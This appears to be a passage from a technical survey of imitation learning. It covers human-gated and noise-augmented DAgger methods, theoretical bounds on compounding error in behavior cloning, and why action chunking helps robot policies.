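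People may also give worse answers when they aren't driving. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people steer well because they feel how the car responds. In DAgger's simplest form, the person turns a wheel that has no effect on the car. If the expert has control at random steps, only some of the expert's commands affect the car. This feels like a delay, and people tend to overcorrect.

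An alternative, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), lets the person decide who drives. The learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control. HG-DAgger adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 meters. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions, then added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. DAgger's results became erratic in later rounds, when the learner had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the delay the expert felt had spoiled the labels. They also ran a real car among simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision,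 DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger did neither. The rates per meter imply that the first two policies each drove only about a kilometer, and Kelly and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference.

The no-regret proof doesn't cover human gating, because it needs labels on all the states that the current policy reaches, and HG-DAgger has labels only from the person's recoveries. Errors too small to prompt an intervention go uncorrected. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, describe a tradeoff in which the labels are better but the labeled states match the learner's less closely. Safety also depends on someone watching constantly and reacting fast enough, and Kelly and colleagues rule the method out for tasks where people can't do this.

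Robotics researchers have nevertheless taken up human gating widely. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses it to train a robot that folds clothes, with an operator who takes over when a fold goes wrong and brings the cloth back to a workable state. Other recent work tries to repair its weaknesses:

- Corrections are rare compared with the robot's own actions, so a policy trained only on them overfits to a few states. *FlowDAgger* (2026) therefore also trains on the robot's successful unaided runs.
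- A sudden handover can itself put the robot in an unusual state. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's commands with the robot's instead of switching between them, and its success rate was at least 30 percentage points above HG-DAgger's on both of its real-world tasks.
- By the time an error is visible it may be too late. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), operators make corrections before the robot errs, with the help of a preview in an extended-reality display.

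### The cost of asking

DAgger requires an expert action for every state of every run, and HG-DAgger requires the expert's constant attention even when nothing goes wrong. A third option is for the robot to ask for help when it is uncertain. Kelly and colleagues provide some evidence that this could work. They trained a set of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They then set a threshold based on the uncertainty when the person had taken over. Simulated runs that began in states above the threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of runs that began below it, and 20 times the rate of leaving the road. However, an uncertainty signal doesn't help when the policy is wrong but its measured uncertainty is low.

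*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) reduces the teacher's work on each request for help. The robot shows its planned action along with the request. If the plan is right, the teacher only has to approve it, and the approved plan becomes a demonstration. If the plan is wrong for the current command but right for another, the teacher can relabel it. For example, if the command was to pick up the red block, a plan to pick up the blue one can still serve as an example of picking up the blue block. The teacher has to demonstrate only when neither applies. The method automatically adjusts the threshold for requests to meet a chosen target, such as a minimum success rate. It suits robots that choose among ready-made skills such as grasping or pushing, because a person can't approve plans many times a second.

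In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), a robot inserting parts requests human help when the contact forces differ from those it predicted, so one person can supervise several robots.

The burden should also fall as the learner improves. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), a person steered a robot with occasional inputs on three real tasks: inserting bread, hanging a cup and pushing a ball. Successive DAgger rounds raised the success rate on all three, while the number of steering inputs fell or stayed about the same. *DeMaVLA* suggests using the intervention rate to decide when to stop collecting data. That seems reasonable as a rough guide, but the rate also depends on the operator, who will intervene less often when tired or after coming to trust the robot, even if the policy has not improved.

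### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Examples of recovery can be collected without having the learner make the mistakes. In DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), the expert stays in control for the whole demonstration while the system adds random noise to the expert's commands, so the robot keeps drifting off course and the expert keeps bringing it back. ALVINN's training had a similar aim, but Pomerleau's software generated the off-center images and the corrections, whereas both are real in DART.

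The noise should be about as large as the learner's errors. Too little leaves the edge of the road out of the data, and too much shows states the learner will never reach. Since the learner's errors are unknown before training, Laskey and colleagues alternate between the two:

1. Collect some demonstrations with the current noise level and train a policy on them.
2. Measure the gap between the policy's actions and the expert's on demonstrations. For a single steering command, the new noise variance is the average squared gap, $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\pi(s) - \pi^*(s))^2\big]$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy so far.
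3. Scale the noise up or down to match a guess of the final policy's error in use, collect more demonstrations, and repeat.

Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger on four simulated robots that learned to walk or run, with a trained program as the expert. DART did as well as DAgger on all four, and on the most complex, a humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computation time. Adding noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. A physical humanoid running those policies would have fallen often. Adding noise of a fixed size, instead of adjusting it as DART does, worked badly.

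Four people also taught a real robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. The robot succeeded 49% of the time after ordinary demonstrations and 79% after DART. With twice the noise variance, it succeeded 72% of the time, perhaps because the noise had become hard for people to handle. The improvement from ordinary demonstrations to DART is large, but the experiment had only four teachers and did not include DAgger.

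Laskey and colleagues' theoretical argument for noise is weaker than the experimental evidence. They bound the harm from the shift using a distance between the learner's runs and the demonstrations, and prove that Gaussian noise reduces this distance. But without noise the distance is infinite as soon as the learner deviates from the expert, so any amount of noise reduces it, even far too much. Random noise also differs from a learner's mistakes, which tend to be systematic. For example, a policy that always stops in front of obstacles will end up in states that an expert subject to small random disturbances may seldom reach.

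Wang and Kantor combine noise with human-gated corrections. Their Policy-Calibrated DAgger records interventions without noise, so the expert never has to control a shaking robot. It adds the noise afterwards by shifting the recorded positions and using a simple controller to calculate a smooth path back to the expert's trajectory. Pomerleau did something similar with camera images, but here the policy's own errors determine the size of the shifts.

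Wang and Kantor estimate those errors for diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. If the policy starts instead from an expert action with a little noise added, it returns something close to the expert's action. With more noise, it returns something closer to what it would produce on its own. They simulate runs at 13 noise levels, measure how far from the expert's path the robot settles at each, and extrapolate to the policy acting alone.

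They tested the method on a simulated flat robot arm with three links that has to reach a goal among obstacles. Cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of trials. The success rates after rounds of corrections were as follows, with noise measured in multiples of the arm's typical movement per step:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, no noise | 79.9% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
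| Fixed noise of 4 | 82.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| Fixed noise of 16 | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | 82.0% | 86.5% | 89.3% |

Most of the improvement over cloning comes from the corrections. Calibrated noise adds an average of 2.8 percentage points to HG-DAgger over the five rounds, about as much as the best fixed noise level, but without a search for that level. The best fixed level fell from between 8 and 16 in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth, as expected if the noise has to match the errors of an improving policy.

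On a second simulated task, in which an arm reaches for a lever in a cramped engine room, HG-DAgger did no better than cloning (58.1% success after two rounds, against 58.0%). Most failures were collisions within the first second, leaving little time to intervene. Calibrated noise raised the success rate to 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, with standard errors of four to five points. The expert in both tasks was a planning program that stepped in according to fixed rules, so these results don't show how well the method works with people, whose corrections are less consistent.

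## Is cloning from fixed demonstrations bound to be worse?

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for cloning and the $uT\varepsilon$ bound for DAgger both assume a given error rate $\varepsilon$. They don't show how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach it, or whether a better way of learning from the same demonstrations would avoid quadratic growth. A fairer comparison fixes the number of expert runs, $n$, and measures how the performance gap between learner and expert grows with the horizon. Theorists who made this comparison reached results that seem to contradict each other. In one, quadratic growth is unavoidable even when the learner can query the expert, while in another, plain cloning already has linear growth.

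### A limit for every learner

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any learner given $n$ runs, there is a task with $S$ situations on which its total loss exceeds the expert's by at least about $ST^2/n$. This holds even if the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation at the same step. It also holds if the learner may use the $n$ runs to try its own policies and ask the expert about every situation it reaches, as DAgger does. Cloning from $n$ recorded runs of a deterministic expert achieves the same rate, so querying the expert doesn't improve the worst-case rate.

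The proof depends on situations that never come up in the $n$ runs, where the learner has to guess because it knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads. Suppose a task has 100 rare situations, each with probability $1/n$ of coming up at any given step. Each offers two actions, and the wrong one leads to a dead end where every step costs 1. With $n = 10{,}000$ runs, the chance that a given rare situation has never come up at a given step is about 37%, so the learner guesses wrong with probability about 0.0018 per step. Its expected extra cost is about 9 over 100 steps and about 33 over 200 steps, nearly four times as much. Asking the expert doesn't help, because a learner in control sees no more new situations per run than the expert does, and nothing it learns in the dead end gets it out.

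In this example, the learner can't infer the right action for a situation at step 6 from the right action for the same situation at step 5. Learning is much easier if the expert follows the same rule at every step. Each rare situation then comes up about 100 times in 10,000 runs of 100 steps, so the learner has almost certainly seen it. For the learner to miss these situations, they would have to be 100 times as rare, and then the expected extra cost is only 0.09. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps means they would have to be 200 times as rare, and the cost also doubles, to 0.18.

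### Counting whole runs

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a general version of this. The learner picks a policy from a finite class, and $m$ is the natural logarithm of the number of policies in it. The total cost of a run lies between 0 and $R$, so $R = T$ if each step can cost up to 1. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and that the class contains the expert's policy. Leaving out constants, the older analysis of cloning and the new one give

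$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \lesssim RT\,\frac{m}{n} \quad\text{(older)}, \qquad J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \lesssim R\,\frac{m}{n} \quad\text{(new)}.$$

With $T = R = 1{,}000$, $m = 10$ (about 22,000 policies) and $n = 10{,}000$, the older bound is 1,000, which is the largest possible loss in a run. The new bound is 1, or about 11 with the theorem's actual constants and 95% confidence, which is still only around 1% of the maximum.

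Both analyses give $m/n = 0.001$, but for different quantities. In the older one, 0.001 is the error rate per step. A run has 1,000 steps, so nearly every run could contain an error, and one early error can spoil the rest of the run. In the newer one, 0.001 is the chance that a run contains any error. So 999 runs in 1,000 match the expert from start to finish, the other falls short of the expert by at most 1,000, and the average shortfall is at most 1.

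To see why a learner can control this chance, suppose that all the policies in the class are deterministic and the learner picks one that agrees with every recorded action. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in one run out of 1,000 would match all the actions in 10,000 recorded runs with probability $0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$. Among 22,000 such policies, we would expect about one to match by luck. For a policy that departs in one run out of 500, the probability is about two in a billion. These probabilities don't depend on the length of the runs.

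The test uses the expert's runs, while the cost depends on the learner's. This makes no difference for whole runs, because the expert and the learner act identically until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever is in control. The proof of the quadratic bound uses the same fact, but it estimates this chance by adding up the error rates of all the steps, which introduces the extra factor of $T$.

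Neural networks usually output a probability for each action and seldom fit the data perfectly, so Foster and colleagues analyze cloning with the logarithmic loss, or log loss:

$$\sum_{\text{runs}}\;\sum_{\text{steps}} \ln \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $a$ is the expert's action in situation $s$. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the policy with the lowest log loss is the one that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most probable. Standard results on this kind of fitting then limit how far the learner's distribution of runs can be from the expert's. The measure is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions, and it is at most about $2m/n$. For a deterministic expert, this also limits the chance that a run deviates.

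Counting wrong actions works just as well as the log loss if the learner can bring the count to zero. But if training stops with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the extra cost can again reach $RT\varepsilon$. With the log loss, stopping $\varepsilon$ short of the minimum adds only about $R\varepsilon$. This comparison slightly favors the log loss, because its $\varepsilon$ is a total per run and the other is an average per step. A clearer advantage is that the log loss can also handle experts who sometimes act at random.

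### Why the two results are compatible

If a policy has a separate rule for every step, the learner must choose $T$ rules instead of one. If $m_1$ is the logarithm of the number of rules available at each step, then $m = Tm_1$, and the new bound becomes $T^2m_1/n$ when $R = T$. This is the quadratic growth that Rajaraman and colleagues proved unavoidable. The linear result needs a class whose size doesn't grow with the horizon, such as a single network that makes the decision at every step. Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical work on imitation uses one.

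Querying the expert can't improve on the linear rate in general either. Foster and colleagues describe a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies on which every learner falls short of the expert by at least about $T/n$, even if it can query the expert. Mistakes in this task are easy to recover from ($u = 1$), so the usual argument for DAgger applies, yet DAgger has no advantage here. When each step has its own rule and mistakes are recoverable, a version of DAgger does help, reducing $T^2m_1/n$ to about $uTm_1/n$.

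These are worst-case statements, and interaction can help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In a two-step example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's first move is random in a complicated way. A cloner has to learn that pattern, while an interactive learner can ignore it and learn how to recover at the second step. In another of their examples, a state the expert never visits would reveal which of two policies the expert follows. A learner that deliberately visited that state would find out at once, but DAgger has no mechanism for doing so.

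### Tests with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by changing the horizon of several tasks, including Walker2d, in which a simulated figure walks by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player destroys enemies. In both, the expert was a neural network, and the learner had the same architecture with fresh weights. They scaled rewards to make the expert's total 1 at every horizon, so if the learner's unscaled shortfall grew linearly with the horizon, its scaled shortfall would stay constant. Between 50 and 500 steps, the scaled shortfall for a given number of demonstrations stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suspect that BeamRider improved because a run of 500 steps contains ten times as many examples as a run of 50.

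The language task gave a less clear result. A small transformer, the expert, had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and a second transformer learned from its output. The learner fell further short of the expert as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder, which makes $m$ larger, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did grow with length. In a simple driving game, both the shortfall and the complexity measure grew much less. The explanation fits the theory, but these measurements can't rule out that compounding errors caused some of the growth in the shortfall.

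The experiments also give little evidence that the choice of loss matters in practice. In Walker2d and the driving game, cloning with squared error did about as well as with the log loss.

### Experts who act at random

An expert who sometimes chooses at random is harder to copy, because each run shows only one of the actions the expert might have taken at each step. For such experts, Foster and colleagues' bound is roughly $R\sqrt{m/n}$ in the worst case. In the running example this is $1{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.001} \approx 32$, compared with 1 for a deterministic expert. To keep this bound constant as the horizon grows, the number of demonstrations has to grow with $T^2$. A matching lower bound applies even to learners that query the expert, so querying does not solve the problem in general.

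The bound improves if no single action can change the expected total by more than a constant, up or down. This condition is similar to recoverability but slightly stricter. When the constant is 1, the bound is about $\sqrt{Tm/n} + Tm/n$, or 2 in the example, and the number of demonstrations only has to grow in proportion to $T$.

### When the learner can't match the expert

All of these guarantees assume that the expert's policy is in the learner's class. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* lists reasons why it often isn't. A human driver can read a hand gesture at an intersection that the car's perception system can't. A humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies, and even two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing faults. A learner that can't match the expert will make some mistakes, and the paper argues for interaction because the recordings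 don't show which mistakes would have serious consequences.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that if no policy in the class matches the expert, cloning with the log loss can select a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is about $T$ times that of the best policy in the class. Their main example is a language model that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which is cloning with the log loss where each token is an action.

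A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one expert run in 10,000 is of an unusual kind and that each run has 1,000 steps. Policy A copies the expert perfectly in ordinary runs, but in the unusual ones it gives the expert's action a probability of only 37% at each step. Each of those steps adds about 1 to the log loss, so A's average loss per run is $1{,}000/10{,}000 = 0.1$. Policy B gives every complete run of the expert, of either kind, a probability of 91.4%, for an average loss of 0.09. B therefore has the lower log loss, even though it departs from the expert in almost 9% of runs, compared with 0.01% for A. Extra demonstrations don't help, because B's average loss would still be lower.

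Changing the loss function isn't enough to fix this. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can end up with a factor of about $T$. The proof also covers some interactive methods, including forward training. But it uses an extreme task, whose best policy is at a squared distance of only $2^{-T}$ from the expert, so even $T$ times that distance is negligible for long runs. It is an open question whether every such method would also fail on a more realistic task. The weakness of the log loss doesn't depend on this extreme case.

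One method keeps the factor constant by comparing each candidate with every other on whole runs, but this takes too much computation for large classes. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant as $T$ grows for a simple family of language models. The demonstrations contain the information needed to avoid the problem, but extracting it may be infeasible.

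Interaction with the expert can make it easier for a weak learner to succeed. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, consider learners that can't represent the expert's policy but can represent its value function, which gives the expected total reward for taking an action and then leaving the rest to the expert. The value function can be much simpler than the policy, for example when the expert chooses between equally good actions in a complicated way that doesn't affect the reward. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert in situations the learner reaches and requires only that the learner can represent the value function. They also proved that learners restricted to recordings can't, in general, succeed under this condition alone.

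In simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues gave the expert a network 64 units wide and made the learner's network progressively narrower. OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. DAgger also queries the expert, so its weaker results suggest that querying explains only part of OVI's advantage. The theorem's bound grows at least with the fifth power of the horizon, which makes it a poor guide to how many queries a real task needs.

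### Noisy demonstrations

The demonstrations may also come from a worse policy than the one the learner should match. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability $\eta$ at each step, and compare the learner with the noise-free expert. In the worst case, the number of recorded demonstrations needed for runs of $T$ steps grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. If $\eta = 0.2$, only about one run of 31 steps in 1,000 is free of noise, and after a wrong action the recording may show situations that the noise-free expert would never reach. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in its own situations, the number of rounds needed grows only as about $T^2$, because the expert's noise doesn't take the learner's run off course and each answer is still informative.

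In Sriraman and colleagues' first experiment, small language models were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step. The teacher made an error with probability 0.2 at each token and produced only noise after its first error. Students learned nothing from this teacher through cloning or through standard on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores text the student has written. Students trained with NAIL, the researchers' variant of on-policy distillation, reached perfect accuracy. In NAIL the student always writes its most probable token during training, while in the standard version it samples at random. Interaction alone was therefore not enough, and how the student generated its runs also mattered. With a clean teacher, most methods worked and students learned fastest by cloning, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest.

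### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learner almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that this removes the basis of the log-loss guarantee for deterministic experts. A learner can fit a smooth function to within about $1/n$ from $n$ exact examples and still be slightly off at every new point. A run then deviates somewhere with probability 1, however many demonstrations there are, so the learner's performance depends on whether small deviations grow.

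A cloned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps $T$, even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies out quickly. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks that are stable both when left alone and when the expert is in control, with an expert policy that is smooth and deterministic. The learner's extra cost in these tasks is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the training error achievable from $n$ demonstrations, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learner's policy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

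The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the policy adds a correction $u_x$ or $u_y$ to each. With one choice of numbers from their construction, the next state is

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x' = 1.2x + 0.3y + u_x, \qquad y' = -0.3x + 0.6y + u_y$$
$$\text{System 2:}\quad x' = -0.95x + 0.3y + u_x, \qquad y' = 0.6y + u_y$$

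1. The expert for System 1 uses $u_x = -1.2x - 0.3y$, and the expert for System 2 uses $u_x = 0.95x - 0.3y$. Each brings $x$ to zero in one step.
2. The relevant demonstrations start with $x = 0$, and the expert keeps it there. The recordings from the two systems are then identical. They show that $u_x = -0.3y$ when $x$ is zero, and nothing about what to do when it isn't.
3. Near zero, a smooth policy that fits these recordings is approximately $u_x = ax - 0.3y$ for some number $a$. Any error in $x$ is then multiplied at each step by $1.2 + a$ in System 1 and by $a - 0.95$ in System 2.
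4. The error shrinks in System 1 only if $a$ is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in System 2 only if $a$ is between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of $a$ works for both.

The best compromise, $a = -0.125$, multiplies the size of the error by 1.075 at each step, whichever system it is. An error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.14 after 100 steps. In the full construction, the initial error comes from other runs, which start in a region where the learner has to fit a complicated function and gets it slightly wrong.

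A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't match the recordings. In System 1, the influence of $y$ on $x$ keeps $x$ in check when nobody intervenes, and copying the expert's $-0.3y$ cancels that influence.

The result covers any algorithm that learns only from the recordings, even if it knows the cost function, as long as it produces what Simchowitz and colleagues call a simple policy. Such a policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and is either deterministic or adds noise that is the same in every state. A learner that knew the system's equations could avoid the problem by choosing a suitable $a$. If the system is unstable when left alone, the growth can be as fast as $2^T$, and no kind of policy avoids it.

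Cloning can do better with better data. If the expert's runs are spread smoothly over a region around the usual path, the recordings include cases where $x$ isn't zero. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, with such data and an expert that keeps the system stable, the extra loss from ordinary cloning is at most proportional to $T$ times the total training error, plus a term for gaps in the spread. This is a firmer theoretical reason to add noise to demonstrations, as DART does, than DART's own analysis provides. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also argues for exploratory data.

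Richer policies can also escape the stable construction. In a simpler problem with one coordinate, $x' = \pm 1.2x + u$, the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that alternates between $u = -1.2x$ and $u = 1.2x$ brings $x$ to zero within two steps, because one of the two cancels the error. A policy with a memory could work out the sign from how $x$ responded to its last action. Choosing between the two actions at random at each step removes the error quickly in most runs, but makes it much larger in a few.

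Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their stable construction. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose. Even random commands did better than the learned policies over long runs, because the system settles by itself. Diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the state, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing several predicted actions in a row (action chunking) helped further.

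Walker2d also has continuous actions, but cloning's error did not grow exponentially there. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it does in some tasks, but their theorem doesn't establish how common those tasks are. The log-loss theorem doesn't explain the good result in Walker2d either, because the learner could not match the expert's joint movements exactly.

### Growth rates compared

The rates below are worst-case and omit constants. The loss at each step is at most 1, except in entries that measure distance or the number of demonstrations.

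| Conditions | Growth with the horizon $T$ | Does querying the expert help? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert in the class, separate rule for each step | Extra cost $T^2m_1/n$ | Only if mistakes are recoverable | Rajaraman and colleagues; Foster and colleagues |
| Deterministic expert in the class, one shared policy | Extra cost $Tm/n$ | Not in general | Foster and colleagues |
| Random expert in the class, one shared policy | Extra cost $T\sqrt{m/n}$ | Not in general | Foster and colleagues |
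| The same, if no action changes the expected total by more than a constant | Extra cost $\sqrt{Tm/n} + Tm/n$ | Not in general | Foster and colleagues |
| Expert outside the class, log loss | Squared distance from the expert up to about $T$ times the best available, for any $n$ | Yes, if the learner can represent the expert's value function | Rohatgi and colleagues; Viano and colleagues |
| Expert with noise $\eta$, judged against the clean expert | Demonstrations needed grow like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$ | Yes, the need then grows with about $T^2$ | Sriraman and colleagues |
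| Continuous actions, stable system, simple policy | Extra cost at least $1.05^T$ times the training error, up to a ceiling | Outside the theorem | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, unstable system, any policy | Extra cost at least $2^T$ times the training error, up to a ceiling | Outside the theorem | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, spread-out demonstrations, expert keeps the system stable | Extra cost at most $T$ times the total training error, plus a term for gaps in the spread | Outside the theorem | Simchowitz and colleagues |

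## Do robots and language models go astray through their own actions?

The bounds describe worst cases, so they don't show how many failures of working systems come from compounding error. Robots are worth examining because most robots trained by cloning now use a technique that people usually explain as a defense against it. Language models are also worth examining because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next.

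### Action chunking

A policy with action chunking predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several of them before observing again. A robot that acts ten times a second and executes eight actions at a time moves for 0.8 seconds without feedback. Chunking makes the robot slower to react, but the robot usually succeeds more often. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as opening a drawer, with 50 human demonstrations for each task. Single-action policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 89.2% for chunked policies.

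The usual explanation is that chunking shortens the horizon. A 200-step task takes only 25 decisions if each covers eight steps, so the policy has fewer chances to react badly to its own earlier mistakes. But each decision now includes eight actions, any of which may be wrong, so the smaller number of decisions is only weak evidence for this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues gave the explanation a firmer basis in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. To illustrate the mechanism with a made-up example, let $x$ be a robot's distance from the expert's path, and suppose it shrinks by a tenth per step if the policy sends no correction $u$, so that the next distance is $x' = 0.9x + u$. The expert stays at $x = 0$, so the demonstrations don't show how to respond elsewhere, and the cloned policy has learned a slightly harmful response,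 $u = 0.2x$.

If the policy observes $x$ at every step, the distance grows by 10% per step and is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Suppose instead that the policy observes $x$ once every ten steps and commits to ten corrections, each 0.7 times the one before. The corrections fade because the predicted sequence describes a run that settles back onto the path. After ten steps the distance is $2 \times 0.9^{10} - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.67$ times its starting value, and after 100 steps it has almost vanished. The policy's response is still harmful, but the policy renews it only once every ten steps, so the system's own stability has time to shrink the distance. A chunk of five steps would be too short, since the distance would still grow by about 1% per chunk.

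The theorem gives a similar result in general. If the system is stable when left alone and the predicted chunks describe stable runs, chunks above a certain length keep the total squared deviation from the expert within a constant multiple of the training error, whatever the horizon. The exponential lower bound for stable systems doesn't apply here because a chunked policy doesn't depend only on the current state. Many robot arms meet the stability condition, because the policy only sets target positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards them. Without such a controller, chunking can make performance worse, and it made it much worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

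Zhang and colleagues also tested chunking on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated assembly task. Their expert was a trained program whose actions depended only on the current state, which the learner could fully observe. Executing longer chunks still raised the success rate sharply. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action of each did not have the same effect, so the gain didn't come just from learning to predict further ahead.

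### Demonstrators with a memory

People demonstrating a task often pause, for example to check that the gripper has a firm hold. Suppose a person always waits ten steps and then lifts. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames gets the same input throughout the pause, so it can at best lift with a probability of about one in ten at each step. The average pause is then about the right length, but around 12% of pauses last 20 steps or more ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). A policy that executes long chunks of actions can cover the whole pause with a single prediction.

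*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the main reason chunking helps. The researchers used four simulated tasks: fastening a leg to a table, pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a gear and completing four kitchen chores. Their policies took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of the 15 the robot executed before looking again.

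With human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate number of actions on all four tasks. With demonstrations from programs that had no memory, success was highest at or near one action and fell as the number increased. For the table-leg task, the researchers then gave the program hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements that depended on its past, and success again peaked at an intermediate number. This is strong evidence that memory matters, because only the demonstrator changed.

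They also tested compounding error directly. If it were the main reason for chunking, reducing it should help most when the robot makes a new observation after every action. They put policies trained on 200 demonstrations of the table-leg task through three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 expert corrections per round. The best number of actions between observations fell slightly for the policy that had learned from the memoryless program and didn't noticeably change for the one that had learned from the program with a memory. The corrections fixed missed insertions, but robots that had learned from the program with a memory still hovered over the leg and repeatedly aligned themselves until time ran out. The expert supplying the corrections had the same hidden memory, so its corrections were as ambiguous as the original demonstrations.

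This endless aligning is also an unusual kind of self-induced shift. Every frame resembles one in the demonstrations, but the robot's actions keep returning it to a situation the expert soon left.

If missing memory is the problem, a longer history should help, and it did. The table-leg policies with two frames of context reached at best 90.6% after 1,000 demonstrations from the program with a memory. Policies with 12 to 20 frames reached 93.2% while executing fewer than four actions at a time. On real robots, the results for two delicate tasks were as follows, with 20 trials per entry:

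| Frames seen | Actions per look | One pill from a bottle | Paper slip into a small bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

With so few trials, the best long-context policy could have beaten the best short-context one by chance. The reversal in which chunk length worked better is more convincing. On both tasks, long chunks did better with two frames and short chunks did better with eight. Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline at 12 frames to the extra data that a longer history requires.

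### What chunking does besides

Both explanations can be true, and which matters more seems to depend on the amount of data. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the table-leg policy did best at four actions per look, but the advantage of chunks disappeared with more data. Zhang and colleagues had also used 100 demonstrations on Tool Hang, which Zeng and colleagues suggest as one reason the results differ. Another is that the Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successes can make the remaining runs look as if they came from an expert with a memory.

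To separate the explanations in another way, Lazzati and colleagues tried delayed policies. These choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Delayed policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so a shorter horizon can't explain their success.

| Task | Single action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
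| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policies did better than the chunked ones. Part of the reason is memory, because an observation from before a pause shows how far into the pause the robot is. But across the 90 tasks, how much chunking helped correlated little with how much the demonstrator's actions depended on the past. Lazzati and colleagues argue that old observations also limit compounding error. The robot had made fewer mistakes when it recorded them, so they are closer to what the expert saw.

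They proved a version of this for smooth, deterministic systems. A single-action policy's extra cost can reach the order of $2^T\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ here measures the distance between the learner's actions and the expert's. If the policy predicts equally well from observations up to $k$ steps old, chunking and delay each reduce the bound to the order of $(k+1)^{T/k}\varepsilon$. With $T = 20$ and $k = 10$, the multiplier on $\varepsilon$ falls from about a million to 121.

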